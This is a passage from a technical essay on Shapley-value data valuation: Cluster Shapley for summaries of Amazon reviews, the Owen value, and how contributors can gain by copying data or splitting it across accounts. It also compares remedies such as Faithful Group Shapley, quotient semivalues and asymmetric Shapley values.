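The third row has the right clusters, with the duplicates together and d on its own. The duplicates get equal values, d gets zero, and the total is 12. But c gets 4.5 instead of 5. Because a and b now always join together, c comes first in half of the orders instead of a third, and it adds less when it comes first.

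These values don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem covers only rules that satisfy the axioms for every utility. Suppose the three clusters stay the same, but the summary is worth 12 with a, b and c together and nothing if any is missing. The three documents are now symmetric and should get equal values, but the clusters {a, b} and {c} get 6 each, so a and b get 3 each and c gets 6.

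Efficiency holds in all these cases. The exact Shapley values of the clusters sum to the utility of all the documents, and splitting a cluster's value doesn't change the total. Permutation sampling over clusters also gives the right total in every run.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan state the four axioms in an appendix, but only for exact Shapley values. They also repeat Ghorbani and Zou's mistaken claim about uniqueness without the efficiency axiom there.

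### Adding up values when the clusters change

Cluster Shapley is additive if the clusters are the same for every utility. The Shapley values of the clusters are additive, and they stay additive when each is divided by a fixed number of documents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that a platform could rate summaries on several criteria, such as coverage and accuracy, and use the same clusters for all of them. Each document's values for one query would then add up across the criteria.

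However, the method forms new clusters for each query. Suppose the two topics in our example are two queries. Documents c and d contain nothing about the first, so they share a cluster. Document c is useful for the second but d isn't, so the method separates them.

| Query and clusters | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query: {a, b}, {c, d} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second query: {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0 |
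| Sum of the two queries | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both queries valued together: {a, b}, {c, d} | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The owner of c gets $450 if the platform values the queries separately, but $225 if it values them together with the first set of clusters. This difference violates additivity, but the separate values are closer to the exact ones. Using the same clusters for all queries would restore additivity, but it would also treat c and d as equivalent for queries where they aren't.

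A platform that always values queries separately and adds up the results won't show contributors two conflicting totals. But it can't justify those totals by saying they equal the Cluster Shapley values for the combined queries.

### What the error bound guarantees

Ye and Yoganarasimhan split the error in a document's value into two parts. If document i belongs to cluster G, which contains |G| documents, their bound is

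$$|\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i|\le b_i+\frac{\delta}{|G|},\qquad b_i=\left|\frac{\phi_G}{|G|}-\phi_i\right|$$

Here φ̃_i is the Cluster Shapley value, φ_i is the document's exact Shapley value, φ_G is the exact value of its cluster, and δ is the largest numerical error in any cluster's value. The coarsening bias, b_i, is the error that remains if we compute the cluster values exactly. In that case δ is zero and the bound equals the actual error. For d in the first clustering, b_i is 2.25.

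This separates clustering error from sampling error, but it doesn't tell a platform how large the clustering error is. Calculating b_i requires the exact value that the method is meant to avoid computing. A platform can measure b_i on a few test queries and hope that other queries are similar.

Even a small, known error bound would guarantee only approximate versions of the axioms, like those of Zhou and colleagues. The values 3.4, 3.4, 4.9 and 0.3 are all within 0.3 of the exact ones, but d gets 0.3 instead of zero. The values from the correct clusters have a larger maximum error of 0.5, yet the duplicates get equal values and d gets zero.

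Sampling errors can cancel out over many queries, but the coarsening bias accumulates because a useless document is overpaid each time it shares a cluster with useful ones.

To relate the bias to ε, Ye and Yoganarasimhan add an assumption. If two documents are a distance of x apart, with x at most ε, the amounts they add to any subset differ by at most Lx, for some constant L. Then

$$b_i\le L\epsilon+\frac{\Gamma_G}{|G|}$$

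where Γ_G is the difference between the cluster's value and the sum of its documents' exact values. They tested the assumption on the Amazon reviews by comparing pairs of reviews across all subsets. For distances up to 0.4, more than 95% of the comparisons satisfied it with L = 2.5.

At a limit of 0.2, Lε is 0.5, almost half the average review's value of 1.084. The assumption also has to hold for every comparison, but up to 5% of cases violate it, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute to randomness in the language model. These exceptions may have little effect on the difference between two Shapley values, because that difference is an average over many subsets.

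The second term is harder to control. Contrary to the appendix, Γ_G isn't always zero for a cluster with one document. In the correct clustering, c is on its own, but Γ is still 0.5 because merging a and b changes what c adds. Reducing the distance between documents in a cluster doesn't remove this error, which occurs in our example even though a and b are exact copies.

In the same test, distant reviews sometimes added similar amounts. Ye and Yoganarasimhan give the example of one document on technical specifications and another on user experience. The assumption allows this, but the method puts such documents in different clusters, so it doesn't ensure that their values are equal.

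### Results on Amazon reviews

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 24 products, with two queries per product based on the attributes reviewers mentioned most often, such as quality or comfort. For each query, they scored all 255 subsets of the eight retrieved reviews, using GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 10 as the utility.

They also tested two simple rules that need only the score of the full summary. An equal split gives every review the same share, and relevance weighting divides the score in proportion to each review's similarity to the query.

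| Method | Average error | Average percentage error | Subsets scored | Misallocated per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33 | 158% | 1 | $15 |
| Relevance weighting | 0.34 | 32% | 1 | $16 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.7 | 0.23 | 26% | 5 | $11 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.5 | 0.19 | 21% | 46 | $9 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.3 | 0.16 | 17% | 97 | $7 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.2 | 0.09 | 12% | 153 | $4 |
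| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 9% | 186 | $2 |

The last column is a rough conversion. Eight reviews with an average value of 1.084 have a total value of about 8.7, and any excess paid to one review comes out of another's share. With a limit of 0.2, about $4 of every $100 would go to the wrong reviews, and computing the values would cost about $0.78 per query instead of $1.30 for exact values.

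The two simple rules have almost the same average error but very different percentage errors. Ye and Yoganarasimhan divide each error by the exact value plus 0.1, so a worthless review that gets an average share has a percentage error of over 1,000%. The equal split's 158% error therefore suggests that it greatly overvalues some nearly worthless reviews. This makes the percentage error more informative about the null-player property.

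Cluster Shapley was most useful when few subsets were evaluated. It reached an average error of about 0.2, while Monte Carlo, truncated Monte Carlo and KernelSHAP all had errors above 0.4 with the same number of subsets. Its advantage shrank as the number of subsets grew, and the methods performed similarly beyond about 150. Truncated Monte Carlo came second overall. It stopped partway through an order when a summary scored within 0.5 of the maximum possible 10, whereas the original version uses the score of the full dataset. It would therefore never stop early on a query whose best summary scores 8.

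The equal split, with an error of 0.33, also beats the sampling methods at those small budgets, even though it assigns value to every useless review. Permutation sampling, by contrast, gives a null player exactly zero in every run. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a method treats useless data correctly. The study averages errors over all reviews and does not report them separately for duplicates or worthless reviews.

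Some of the remaining error is also small compared with other uncertainties. Even with four ratings per summary, a review's Shapley value varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of roughly 0.22. Using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instead of GPT-4o to write the summaries changed the values by a median of 0.28, more than clustering with a limit of 0.2 did.

The evidence for larger sets of documents is weaker. For ten reviews, Ye and Yoganarasimhan combined clustering with Monte Carlo sampling over the clusters and got lower errors than with exact cluster values for the same amount of computation, but they tested only two queries. For 30 documents, they used an artificial utility, the sum of preset document values plus noise. Apart from the noise, every document is then a dummy player that we could value by scoring it alone. In this test, no documents are redundant, and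 merging documents can't change the value of the others.

*MaxShapley* (2025) also values the sources of AI-written answers, but saves computation by changing the utility. Its "max-sum" utility adds up the best available source's score on each key point. The Shapley values are then fast to compute and satisfy the axioms for that utility. But like the original nearest-neighbour utility, the max-sum utility can't represent complementary sources such as a and c. It also gives no extra credit when several sources confirm the same point, though *MaxShapley* lists adding this credit as a possible extension.

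### Splitting a cluster's value unequally

A platform could keep the clusters but replace the equal split, for example by dividing each cluster's value in proportion to what its members score alone. *From Points to Coalitions* uses this rule to divide a large cluster's value among smaller ones. If c scores 3 alone and d scores 0, the rule would give c all 4.5 of the value of {c, d} and d nothing.

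This solves the problem for null players but breaks additivity even when the clusters are fixed. Suppose the clusters are {a}, {b, c} and {d}. On the whole test, {b, c} is worth 9, b alone scores 6 and c alone scores 3, so b gets 6 and c gets 3. On the first topic, b gets 3 and c gets 0, and on the second, b gets 0 and c gets 6. The values for the two topics add up to 3 for b and 6 for c, the reverse of the values for the whole test.

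*From Points to Coalitions* claims that its full method approximately satisfies all four axioms. Its efficiency theorem limits only how far the sum of the values is from the right total, and that total includes a bonus for separating data with different labels. A point that never improves the model could still receive part of the bonus. The analysis also measures errors against an exact version of the same hierarchical method, so it leaves out the coarsening bias.

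Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe another variant, which picks one representative from each cluster and estimates its Shapley value among all the original documents. Every member of the cluster gets that value, and an equal correction to all documents then restores the total. With the correct clusters, this gives the exact values 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 0. But if c and d are clustered together, the result depends on which one is the representative. Both get 3.75 if it is c and 1.25 if it is d. This variant didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and computation on the Amazon reviews.

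### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides each cluster's value according to what its members contribute. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) defines it as a player's average marginal contribution over the joining orders in which the members of each group stay together. We first draw a random order of the clusters, then a random order of the documents within each cluster. As a sum over subsets, the formula is

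$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}}=\sum_{R}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|R|}}\cdot\frac{1}{g\binom{g-1}{|S|}}\left[v(Q_R\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup S)\right]$$

G is the cluster that contains i, and g is its size. R ranges over all subsets of the other m − 1 clusters, and Q_R contains all the documents in the clusters in R. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, the other clusters join "all or nothing", while the members of i's own cluster join one at a time.

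With the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, point c adds 3 if its cluster comes first and 6 if its cluster comes second, whether d joins before or after c, so its Owen value is 4.5. Point d adds nothing in any order and gets 0. Points a and b get 3.75 each.

| Clusters | Cluster Shapley: a, b, c, d | Owen value: a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 3.75, 3.75, 2.25, 2.25 | 3.75, 3.75, 4.5, 0 |
| {a}, {b, d}, {c} | 3.5, 1.75, 5, 1.75 | 3.5, 3.5, 5, 0 |
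| {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 3.75, 3.75, 4.5, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 4.5, 0 |
| {a}, {b, c}, {d} | 3, 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 3, 3.75, 5.25, 0 |

So the Owen value fixes the first two clusterings. In the second, it equals the Shapley value, because grouping b with a null player doesn't change what anyone contributes. The Owen value also satisfies the dummy-player property, because it averages a player's own marginal contributions.

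*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) lists the five axioms from which Owen derived the Owen value. Three are efficiency, additivity and the null-player property. The other two replace ordinary symmetry. Symmetric players must get equal values if they belong to the same group, and two groups must get equal totals if they are symmetric as wholes.

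Each cluster's total is the same as in Cluster Shapley, so in the first clustering a and b still get 7.5 together instead of 7, and c still gets 4.5 instead of 5. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) states additivity for utilities with the same groups, so forming new clusters for each query can still break it.

The improvement requires more computation because we have to add the members of each cluster separately. If eight reviews form two pairs and four single-review clusters, the Owen value needs 191 subsets, compared with 63 for Cluster Shapley and 255 for exact Shapley values. If only one cluster has more than one review, the Owen value needs all 255 subsets, as many as exact Shapley values.

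Grouping reduces the number of subsets much more when there are several large clusters. With thirty documents in six clusters of five, we need 5,823 subsets, compared with more than a billion for exact Shapley values and 63 for Cluster Shapley. For bigger document sets, we can sample orders that keep clusters together, which gives the same guarantees for null documents and the total as ordinary permutation sampling.

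Nested clusters can reduce the work further. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) divides images into nested regions, down to single pixels, and uses the hierarchy to avoid redundant evaluations. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) applies a similar idea to data in networks. It builds on the Winter value, which allows only orders in which each cluster's members join one after another, at every level of the hierarchy.

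A platform can use different rules for different clusters. *The in-group egalitarian Owen values* (Abe and Nakada, 2023) studies a class of rules that includes both the Owen value and equal division within groups, and lets each group have its own rule. A platform could split the value equally among word-for-word copies, where both rules give the same result, and compute the Owen value, which requires evaluating more subsets, only when a cluster contains documents that differ. Equal division is easier to defend for a group whose members agreed to share than for documents that an algorithm grouped together.

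The Owen value still doesn't guarantee symmetry between documents in different clusters. In the last row of the table, a gets 3 and its copy b gets 3.75. Because b is in the same cluster as c, it sometimes joins right after c and adds 9. Point a adds 6 if it joins before both of them and nothing if it joins after both. At $100 per unit, the grouping gives the owner of b $75 more than the owner of a, so contributors have a reason to influence the grouping if they can.

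Averaging the values of known duplicates would give a and b 3.375 each. But we are least likely to recognise paraphrases as duplicates when the embedding model has failed to group them.

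## What happens when contributors choose how their data is grouped or copied?

Contributors can often raise their payments by submitting copies of their data or splitting it among several accounts, even if the values satisfy every axiom. The axioms apply to a fixed list of players and don't restrict who draws it up. In Cluster Shapley, the platform groups the data to save computation, but in a data market the contributors decide what to submit and under how many names.

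Suppose two owners hold the same fact, which is worth 6 however many times it appears in the data. They are symmetric, so each gets 3. If one owner submits the fact twice, the three copies count as three symmetric players. Symmetry and efficiency then give each copy a value of 2, so the owner with two copies gets 4 and the other gets 2. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses this example to argue that the Shapley axioms aren't enough for goods that anyone can copy freely. It proposes another requirement, robustness to replication, which says that an original and its copies together may get at most a small tolerance more than the original would get alone.

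Splitting data can increase a contributor's total share even without copying. Suppose A and B hold data that is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each gets 1/2. If A divides its data into two parts under separate accounts, and both parts are required along with B's data to produce any value, there are again three symmetric players, and A's two accounts get 2/3 in total. With k parts, all of them required, A gets k/(k + 1).

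### When copying pays

In the four-point example, if the owner of point a submits a second copy, the owner's total rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and the value of point b falls from 3.5 to 2.25. But if the owner of point c submits a second copy, the owner's total falls from 5 to 4.5. Only the first copy to join adds anything, and with more copies, one is more likely to join early. Joining early helps the owner of a, because a adds value only if it joins before b, but it hurts the owner of c, because c adds 3 if it joins first and 6 if it joins later.

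Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying never lowers an owner's total Shapley value if the utility has diminishing returns. Diminishing returns means that a player never adds more to a larger subset than to a smaller one contained in it, which isn't true of c. As the owner makes more copies, the total rises towards the utility of the data on its own, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

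In one example with three players, a player adds 3 to the empty set, an average of 2 when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins both. The Shapley value weights these equally, which gives 2. If the player's owner adds one copy of it, the weights for the owner's total become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total rises to 7/3. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested copying with two parties who held different pairs of handwritten digits. With accuracy as the utility, one party's combined Shapley value rose as it added up to four copies of its dataset, and the other party's fell. With a redesigned utility, the two parties' values stayed equal.

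Another option is to use a different semivalue, such as the Banzhaf value. Han and colleagues show that an owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same after the first copy and falls towards zero as the owner adds more. In the example of the shared fact, the two copies get 1.5 each, so their owner still gets 3. But the other owner's value drops from 3 to 1.5, and the values sum to only 4.5. If the market rescales the values to sum to 6, the copier gets 4 and the other owner gets 2, the same as under the Shapley value.

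Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight of small subsets. It would give the copier 2 and the other owner 1, so the copier doesn't benefit from copying, but half of the utility goes to nobody.

### Splitting a dataset among shell companies

The group Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value with each owner's whole dataset as one player. It satisfies the four axioms for a given set of owners, but an owner's value depends on how everyone's data is divided. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which an owner splits a dataset among several companies to get a higher total value.

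Suppose two owners have 1,000 similar records each, and training on m records has a utility of m/(m + 1,000). The total utility is 0.667, and each owner's Shapley value is 0.333. If the second owner splits the data between two companies with 500 records each, the companies' combined value is 0.356 and the first owner's value falls to 0.311. With a separate company for every record, the second owner would get about 0.379, or 57% of the total. If both owners did this, each would again get half the total.

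We can see when splitting pays by measuring how much the two parts overlap. If an owner splits data X into X₁ and X₂, their overlap in the presence of other data T is

$$o(T)=v(T\cup X_1)+v(T\cup X_2)-v(T)-v(T\cup X)$$

Suppose an owner splits a dataset into two parts, and let o(S) be the amount by which the parts' separate contributions to the data S exceed their joint contribution. If there is one other owner, who holds Y, splitting changes the first owner's total Shapley value by [o(∅) − o(Y)]/6. The total therefore rises if the parts overlap more without the other owner's data than with it. The same formula covers copying, with the original and the copy as the two parts.

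| Change | Overlap without the other owner | Overlap with the other owner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the shared fact twice | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Split A into two needed parts | 0 | −1 | 0.167 |
| Split 1,000 similar records in half | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Split {a, b} when the other owner has c | 6 | 9 | −0.5 |

In the last row, an owner of both a and b would lose by splitting, because the total falls from 7.5 to 7.

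Lee and colleagues prove a more general result for records drawn at random from one distribution. Let g(s) be the average utility of s + 1 records minus that of s records. Splitting raises an owner's expected total if

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2)$$

for every s. Economists call this condition prudence. For a learning curve with diminishing returns, it means that the benefit of each extra record keeps shrinking, but by less each time. The curve m/(m + 1,000) satisfies it. The result is about averages over random datasets, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular split will pay.

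They also demonstrated the attack with logistic regression on two groups of 100 artificial data points. Splitting the second group into two, three or four parts lowered the first group's value, although nobody's data had changed.

### Adding up the values of individual records

Lee and colleagues propose the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which is the sum of the Shapley values of a group's individual data points. They prove that it is the only group valuation that satisfies five axioms:

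1. **Null player:** a group gets zero if none of its subsets ever changes the utility of any other data.
2. **Symmetry:** two groups of the same size get equal values if we can pair their members so that replacing any members of one group with their partners never changes the utility.
3. **Linearity:** the values under a weighted sum of utilities are the same weighted sum of the separate values.
4. **Efficiency:** the values of all groups sum to the utility of the full dataset.
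5. **Faithfulness:** a group's value stays the same if the other data is regrouped.

The uniqueness proof starts with every point in its own group. The first four axioms then become the ordinary Shapley axioms, so each point must get its Shapley value. Next, some points form a group S while the others stay separate. By faithfulness the separate points keep their values, and by efficiency S gets the rest, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Finally, by faithfulness, grouping the other points in any way doesn't change the value of S.

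In the four-point example, a gets 3.5 and d gets 0 on their own, so the group {b, c} must get 12 − 3.5 = 8.5. The group Shapley value would give it 9.

Paying owners as if they had already split their data into single points removes the gain from splitting. If A's data consists of two points that are both needed, A gets 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. B therefore gets only 1/3, even if A never tries to manipulate the payments.

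Adding up separate estimates of each point's value is slow for large groups because the errors can accumulate. Lee and colleagues instead start with the group's proportional share of the full utility. For each subset size, they add a correction that depends on how the utility changes when a group member replaces an outsider. For {b, c}, the share is 6 and the corrections add 2.5. If the utility is stable enough, the number of trained models needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n² in the guarantee for adding up separate estimates.

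They compared this algorithm with seven others on artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players, whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. Each method could evaluate 20,000 subsets, and they repeated the test 30 times. Their algorithm had the lowest average error at every size.

Two other experiments tested whether the values change with the grouping:

- **Logos:** They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10. Under the group Shapley value, this raised both brands' royalty shares. Each even got more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The shares under the new method barely changed. This was a single experiment with only two samples per estimate, because each sample took about 30 hours.
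- **Diabetes records:** They grouped data from 442 people in seven ways, using sex, age and body mass index. Under the group Shapley value, the young, middle-aged and old each ranked first among the age groups under at least one grouping. The new method always ranked the young first.

Faithfulness doesn't prevent gains from copying, because a second copy is a new point, not a regrouping of existing ones. The owner who submits the shared fact twice still gets 4. The method can also reward a copier to whom the group Shapley value would give nothing. Suppose one owner holds medical images and their diagnoses, which are worth 1 together and nothing separately, and someone else submits a copy of the diagnoses. The copy is worth nothing alone and adds nothing to the owner's complete dataset, so its group Shapley value is zero. But when points are valued individually, the copy completes the pair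 if it joins after the images and before the original diagnoses. This happens in one of six orders, so the copier gets 1/6.

### Valuing copies as one player

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study owners who change their data as well as how it is grouped. An owner might split the data, duplicate it or make slightly altered versions, then submit the results under several identities. They call this false-name manipulation.

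They prove that no payment rule can meet two requirements in all games where adding data never lowers the utility:

- Every submitted account gets exactly its Shapley value in the game among the submitted accounts.
- No owner can ever gain by replacing one account with several.

The first requirement fixes every payment, so the one profitable split in the example with A and B is enough to prove the theorem. The theorem holds even if the utility can only be 0 or 1. But it doesn't rule out other payment rules, or rules that use trusted information about who owns the accounts. For instance, the unscaled Banzhaf value gives A a total of 1/2 with one or two accounts and 3/8 with three.

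Opening accounts may also cost something. If A and B share $100, A gains $16.67 by splitting into two accounts and another $8.33 by adding a third. If each extra account cost $10, A would stop at two.

Burnat and Davidson's own method values clusters of copies instead of accounts:

1. Link any two submitted items that the available evidence treats as the same. The evidence might be identical files, similar embeddings or a shared source ID.
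2. Put all items connected by a chain of links into one cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard representative, for example by keeping one of several identical copies.
4. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, of each cluster in the game where models train only on the representatives.
5. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts that submitted its items.

Under the resulting quotient semivalue, an owner gains nothing by using false names if two conditions hold. First, the manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, so that the game stays the same. Second, the owner's accounts together must get the same share of each cluster as a single account would. The owner's total is then the same by definition.

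The second condition is easy to break. With the shared fact, all three copies form one cluster worth 6. If the market divides this equally among the three accounts, the owner with two accounts still gets 4. To give each of the two real owners an equal share of 3, the market would need to know that two accounts belong to the same person.

If the conditions hold only approximately, Burnat and Davidson bound the gain by adding up four effects: a change in the owner's share of a cluster, altered copies that end up in new clusters, changes in the values of the other clusters from which the owner is paid, and estimation error. The bound doesn't cover manipulations that merge several of an owner's original clusters.

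Their guarantees also cover only the payments. If the final model trains on all the submitted copies, duplicates can still distort it.

### How well clustering copies works

Burnat and Davidson tested the method with eight data providers, each with 60 artificial examples, and a logistic regression model. They measured manipulation gain, the attacker's total payment divided by the payment for honest reporting. A gain of 1 means the attack did not change the attacker's payment. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

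| Attack | Shapley value of accounts | Banzhaf value of accounts | Quotient Shapley, similarity 0.99 | Quotient Shapley, owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Submit exact duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Submit near-duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When similar items were clustered, the gain from duplicates fell from 1.74 to 0.96. Clustering had no effect on the first attack, because the three accounts submitted different examples and similarity could not link them. The unscaled Banzhaf value discouraged all three attacks without clustering, but rescaling it to a fixed total could change this.

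Burnat and Davidson also used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) and two text datasets (AG News articles and IMDB film reviews), with four providers and 50 examples each. They made near-duplicates by adding random noise to the embeddings, so the results don't show how well the method would catch real paraphrases. The next table gives the manipulation gain at different similarity thresholds, with the thresholds in brackets.

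| Dataset | Shapley value of accounts | Threshold too low | Suitable threshold | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | – | 1.00 (0.90 or more) | – |
| STL-10 | 1.00 | 2.00 (0.50) | 1.00 (0.80–0.95) | – |
| AG News | 1.72 | – | 1.00 (0.90 or less) | 1.78 (0.95 or more) |
| IMDB | 1.90 | 2.02 (0.50) | 1.01 (0.78–0.90) | 1.92 (0.95) |

A threshold of 0.95 works for both image datasets and fails for both text datasets. The image embeddings are about 28 times as long as the text embeddings, so the same amount of noise barely changes their direction. A noisy copy of an image has a similarity of about 0.9998 to the original, compared with about 0.92 for text.

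The image results are a weak test of the method's benefits, because adding near-duplicates hardly raised a provider's value under the ordinary Shapley value. On STL-10 it didn't raise the value at all, so the gain stayed at 1 with a good threshold and doubled with a bad one. Near-duplicates may have had so little effect because each image provider held a different class, which made the providers' data complementary. As with point c, copying complementary data can lower its value.

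Burnat and Davidson suggest choosing the threshold in advance from the similarities between embeddings. For STL-10, they predicted a safe range of 0.78 to 1.00 before running the attacks. The thresholds they tested between 0.80 and 0.95 all worked, while 0.75 gave a gain of 1.70.

### The cost of merging different owners' data

Low thresholds fail because they merge data from independent owners. If all the data falls into one cluster and each account gets an equal share, an attacker with three of six accounts gets half the total. With only one account, the attacker would be one of four and get a quarter, so the gain is a factor of 2.

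Burnat and Davidson compared the two kinds of clustering error by starting from the correct clusters and randomly removing correct links between providers or adding false ones. The attacker submitted near-duplicates, and the accounts in each cluster shared its value equally. Without any clustering, the attacker's gain was 1.71.

| Error rate | Gain with missing links | Gain with false links |
|---|---|---|
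| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 2.46 |

With 20% false links, clustering was already worse than no defence. It is also unfair to honest contributors, who have to share the value of their data with everyone else in their cluster. In a separate set of runs with 20% false links, dividing each cluster's value according to the number of distinct items each provider owned, instead of by accounts, reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But someone still has to decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

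Clustering also saves no computation if most of the data is unique, because there are then almost as many clusters as items. Valuing that many clusters can take much longer than valuing a few accounts.

### What the two remedies miss

The Faithful Group Shapley Value protects against regrouping a fixed set of data, while quotient semivalues protect against copied content.

| Manipulation | Faithful Group Shapley Value | Quotient Shapley value |
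|---|---|---|
| Spread the same records over several accounts | No gain | Can pay unless the market can link the accounts |
| Submit extra copies of your own records | Can pay | No gain if the clusters catch the copies and your share stays the same |
| Cut one record into two that are both needed | Can pay | Can pay |
| Submit copies of someone else's records | Can pay | Can pay |

Burnat and Davidson suggest calculating the Shapley value of each cluster and paying each owner the sum for their clusters. Regrouping the clusters then doesn't change anyone's total. This works if each cluster has one owner, but clusters with several owners still need a rule for dividing the value.

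Neither method detects an owner who cuts a record in two. If A's data was a single record, summing the values of records gives A 1/2 before the cut and 2/3 after it. Checking for similarity doesn't help, because two complementary halves needn't resemble each other. The market could prevent this by defining what counts as a record, for example by treating each article as one record however many files it arrives in.

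Copying from someone else is harder to prevent. If one owner holds a fact worth 6 and a second person submits a copy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value gives each 3. So does the quotient Shapley value if the accounts split the cluster's value equally. The clusters identify matching records, but they can't be used to tell whether one person copied the other, both found the fact independently, or both accounts belong to the same owner. Paying the original owner more would require trustworthy evidence of who had the data first and a rule that favours originals over copies.

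## Should a data valuation have to satisfy these axioms?

Whether a data valuation should satisfy the axioms depends on what the values are for. The case for them is strongest when a buyer divides a payment among people who collected their data independently. Symmetry is harder to defend if we know that one contributor copied another, and additivity matters less if the buyer doesn't pay for a sum of scores. Choosing training data doesn't require symmetry, additivity or the dummy-player property. Few people object to the dummy-player property, but like the others, it depends on which utility we choose.

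### Paying an original and its copy alike

Symmetry gives a copy the same value as the original, which can reward copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data broker who copies an entire training set and adds the copies to it. If the learning algorithm minimises the average loss over all records, doubling every record doesn't change the model or its utility. Each copy is symmetric with its original, so the broker gets half of the total value without improving the model.

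An alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts the data into ordered groups, such as originals first and copies or altered versions second. It averages each point's marginal contribution only over orderings in which each group comes after all the earlier groups. Each group's total value is then exactly what it adds to the earlier groups, so later data can't reduce the value of the originals.

Like every random-order value, it keeps efficiency, additivity and the dummy-player property. Symmetry holds only within each group.

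Zheng and colleagues replace full symmetry with an axiom about pairs of points that each add nothing unless the other is present. Two such points get equal values if they are in the same group. Otherwise the one in the earlier group gets zero, because the utility rises only when the later one joins. The extended version, *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), mistakenly gives this axiom the condition for ordinary symmetry. Taken literally, the axiom would then assign zero to an original point whenever its copy is in a later group, which contradicts the paper's own formula.

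The method in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires less information about the order in which data joins. It uses a graph with an arrow from each source to the data derived from it, and excludes only the orders in which derived data joins before its source. Optional weights make less trusted or legally riskier data more likely to join late. This method also satisfies every axiom except symmetry.

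Suppose b is a copy of a in the four-point example:

| Rule | Required order | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Priority-aware, equal weights | a before b | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | a, c and d before b | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The priority-aware rule transfers b's value to a and leaves c unchanged. But without b, a would get 7.5 and c would get 4.5, so the copy still moves 0.5 from a's owner to c's. The asymmetric rule gives the same values as deleting b. For exact copies, then, a market that knows which record is the copy can delete it and use the ordinary Shapley value. The new rules are more useful for altered or AI-generated data, which may add something to the originals.

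### Results with copied and generated data

Zheng and colleagues tested the asymmetric rule on census records, handwritten digits and handwritten characters, each with added synthetic data. They removed up to 30% of the synthetic data, lowest-valued first. Accuracy improved more with the asymmetric values than with ordinary Shapley values, leave-one-out or random removal. This is plausible because the asymmetric rule measures what synthetic data adds when all the original data is present.

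In another simulation, a broker copied the contributors' images once or twice. The broker's share grew with each round of copying under the ordinary Shapley value, but the contributors' total hardly changed under the asymmetric rule. The second result follows from the asymmetric rule's definition, so it illustrates the rule but isn't independent evidence that the rule is fair.

Lee and colleagues used eight providers with 100 images each. One had original images, one had rotated or blurred versions, and four had images from generative models. The seventh copied images from the first two, and the eighth did the same but changed the labels at random. On handwritten digits, the seventh provider got a positive value under both the ordinary Shapley value and a simple division into originals and derived data, but a negative value with the full graph. Copies can improve a model trained on very few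 images, and the graph excludes many of the orders in which copies are added that early.

Giving the copier a higher weight reduced its value further. But Lee and colleagues chose the weights partly by how useful they expected the data to be. They penalised rotated images, for example, because the test set might not contain any. The valuation is supposed to measure usefulness, so its results depend partly on a prior judgment of the thing it is meant to measure.

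### Who decides the order?

An asymmetric rule needs reliable evidence of where the data came from. If two hospitals record the same fact independently, the equal split that symmetry requires seems fairer than paying only the one that recorded it first.

Coming first can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a and c are the only points and belong to different groups. If a comes first, each gets 6, but if c comes first, c gets 3 and a gets 9. Both owners would rather come second, because complementary data adds more value once the other data is there. A company that buys datasets in stages could therefore give contributors a reason to wait.

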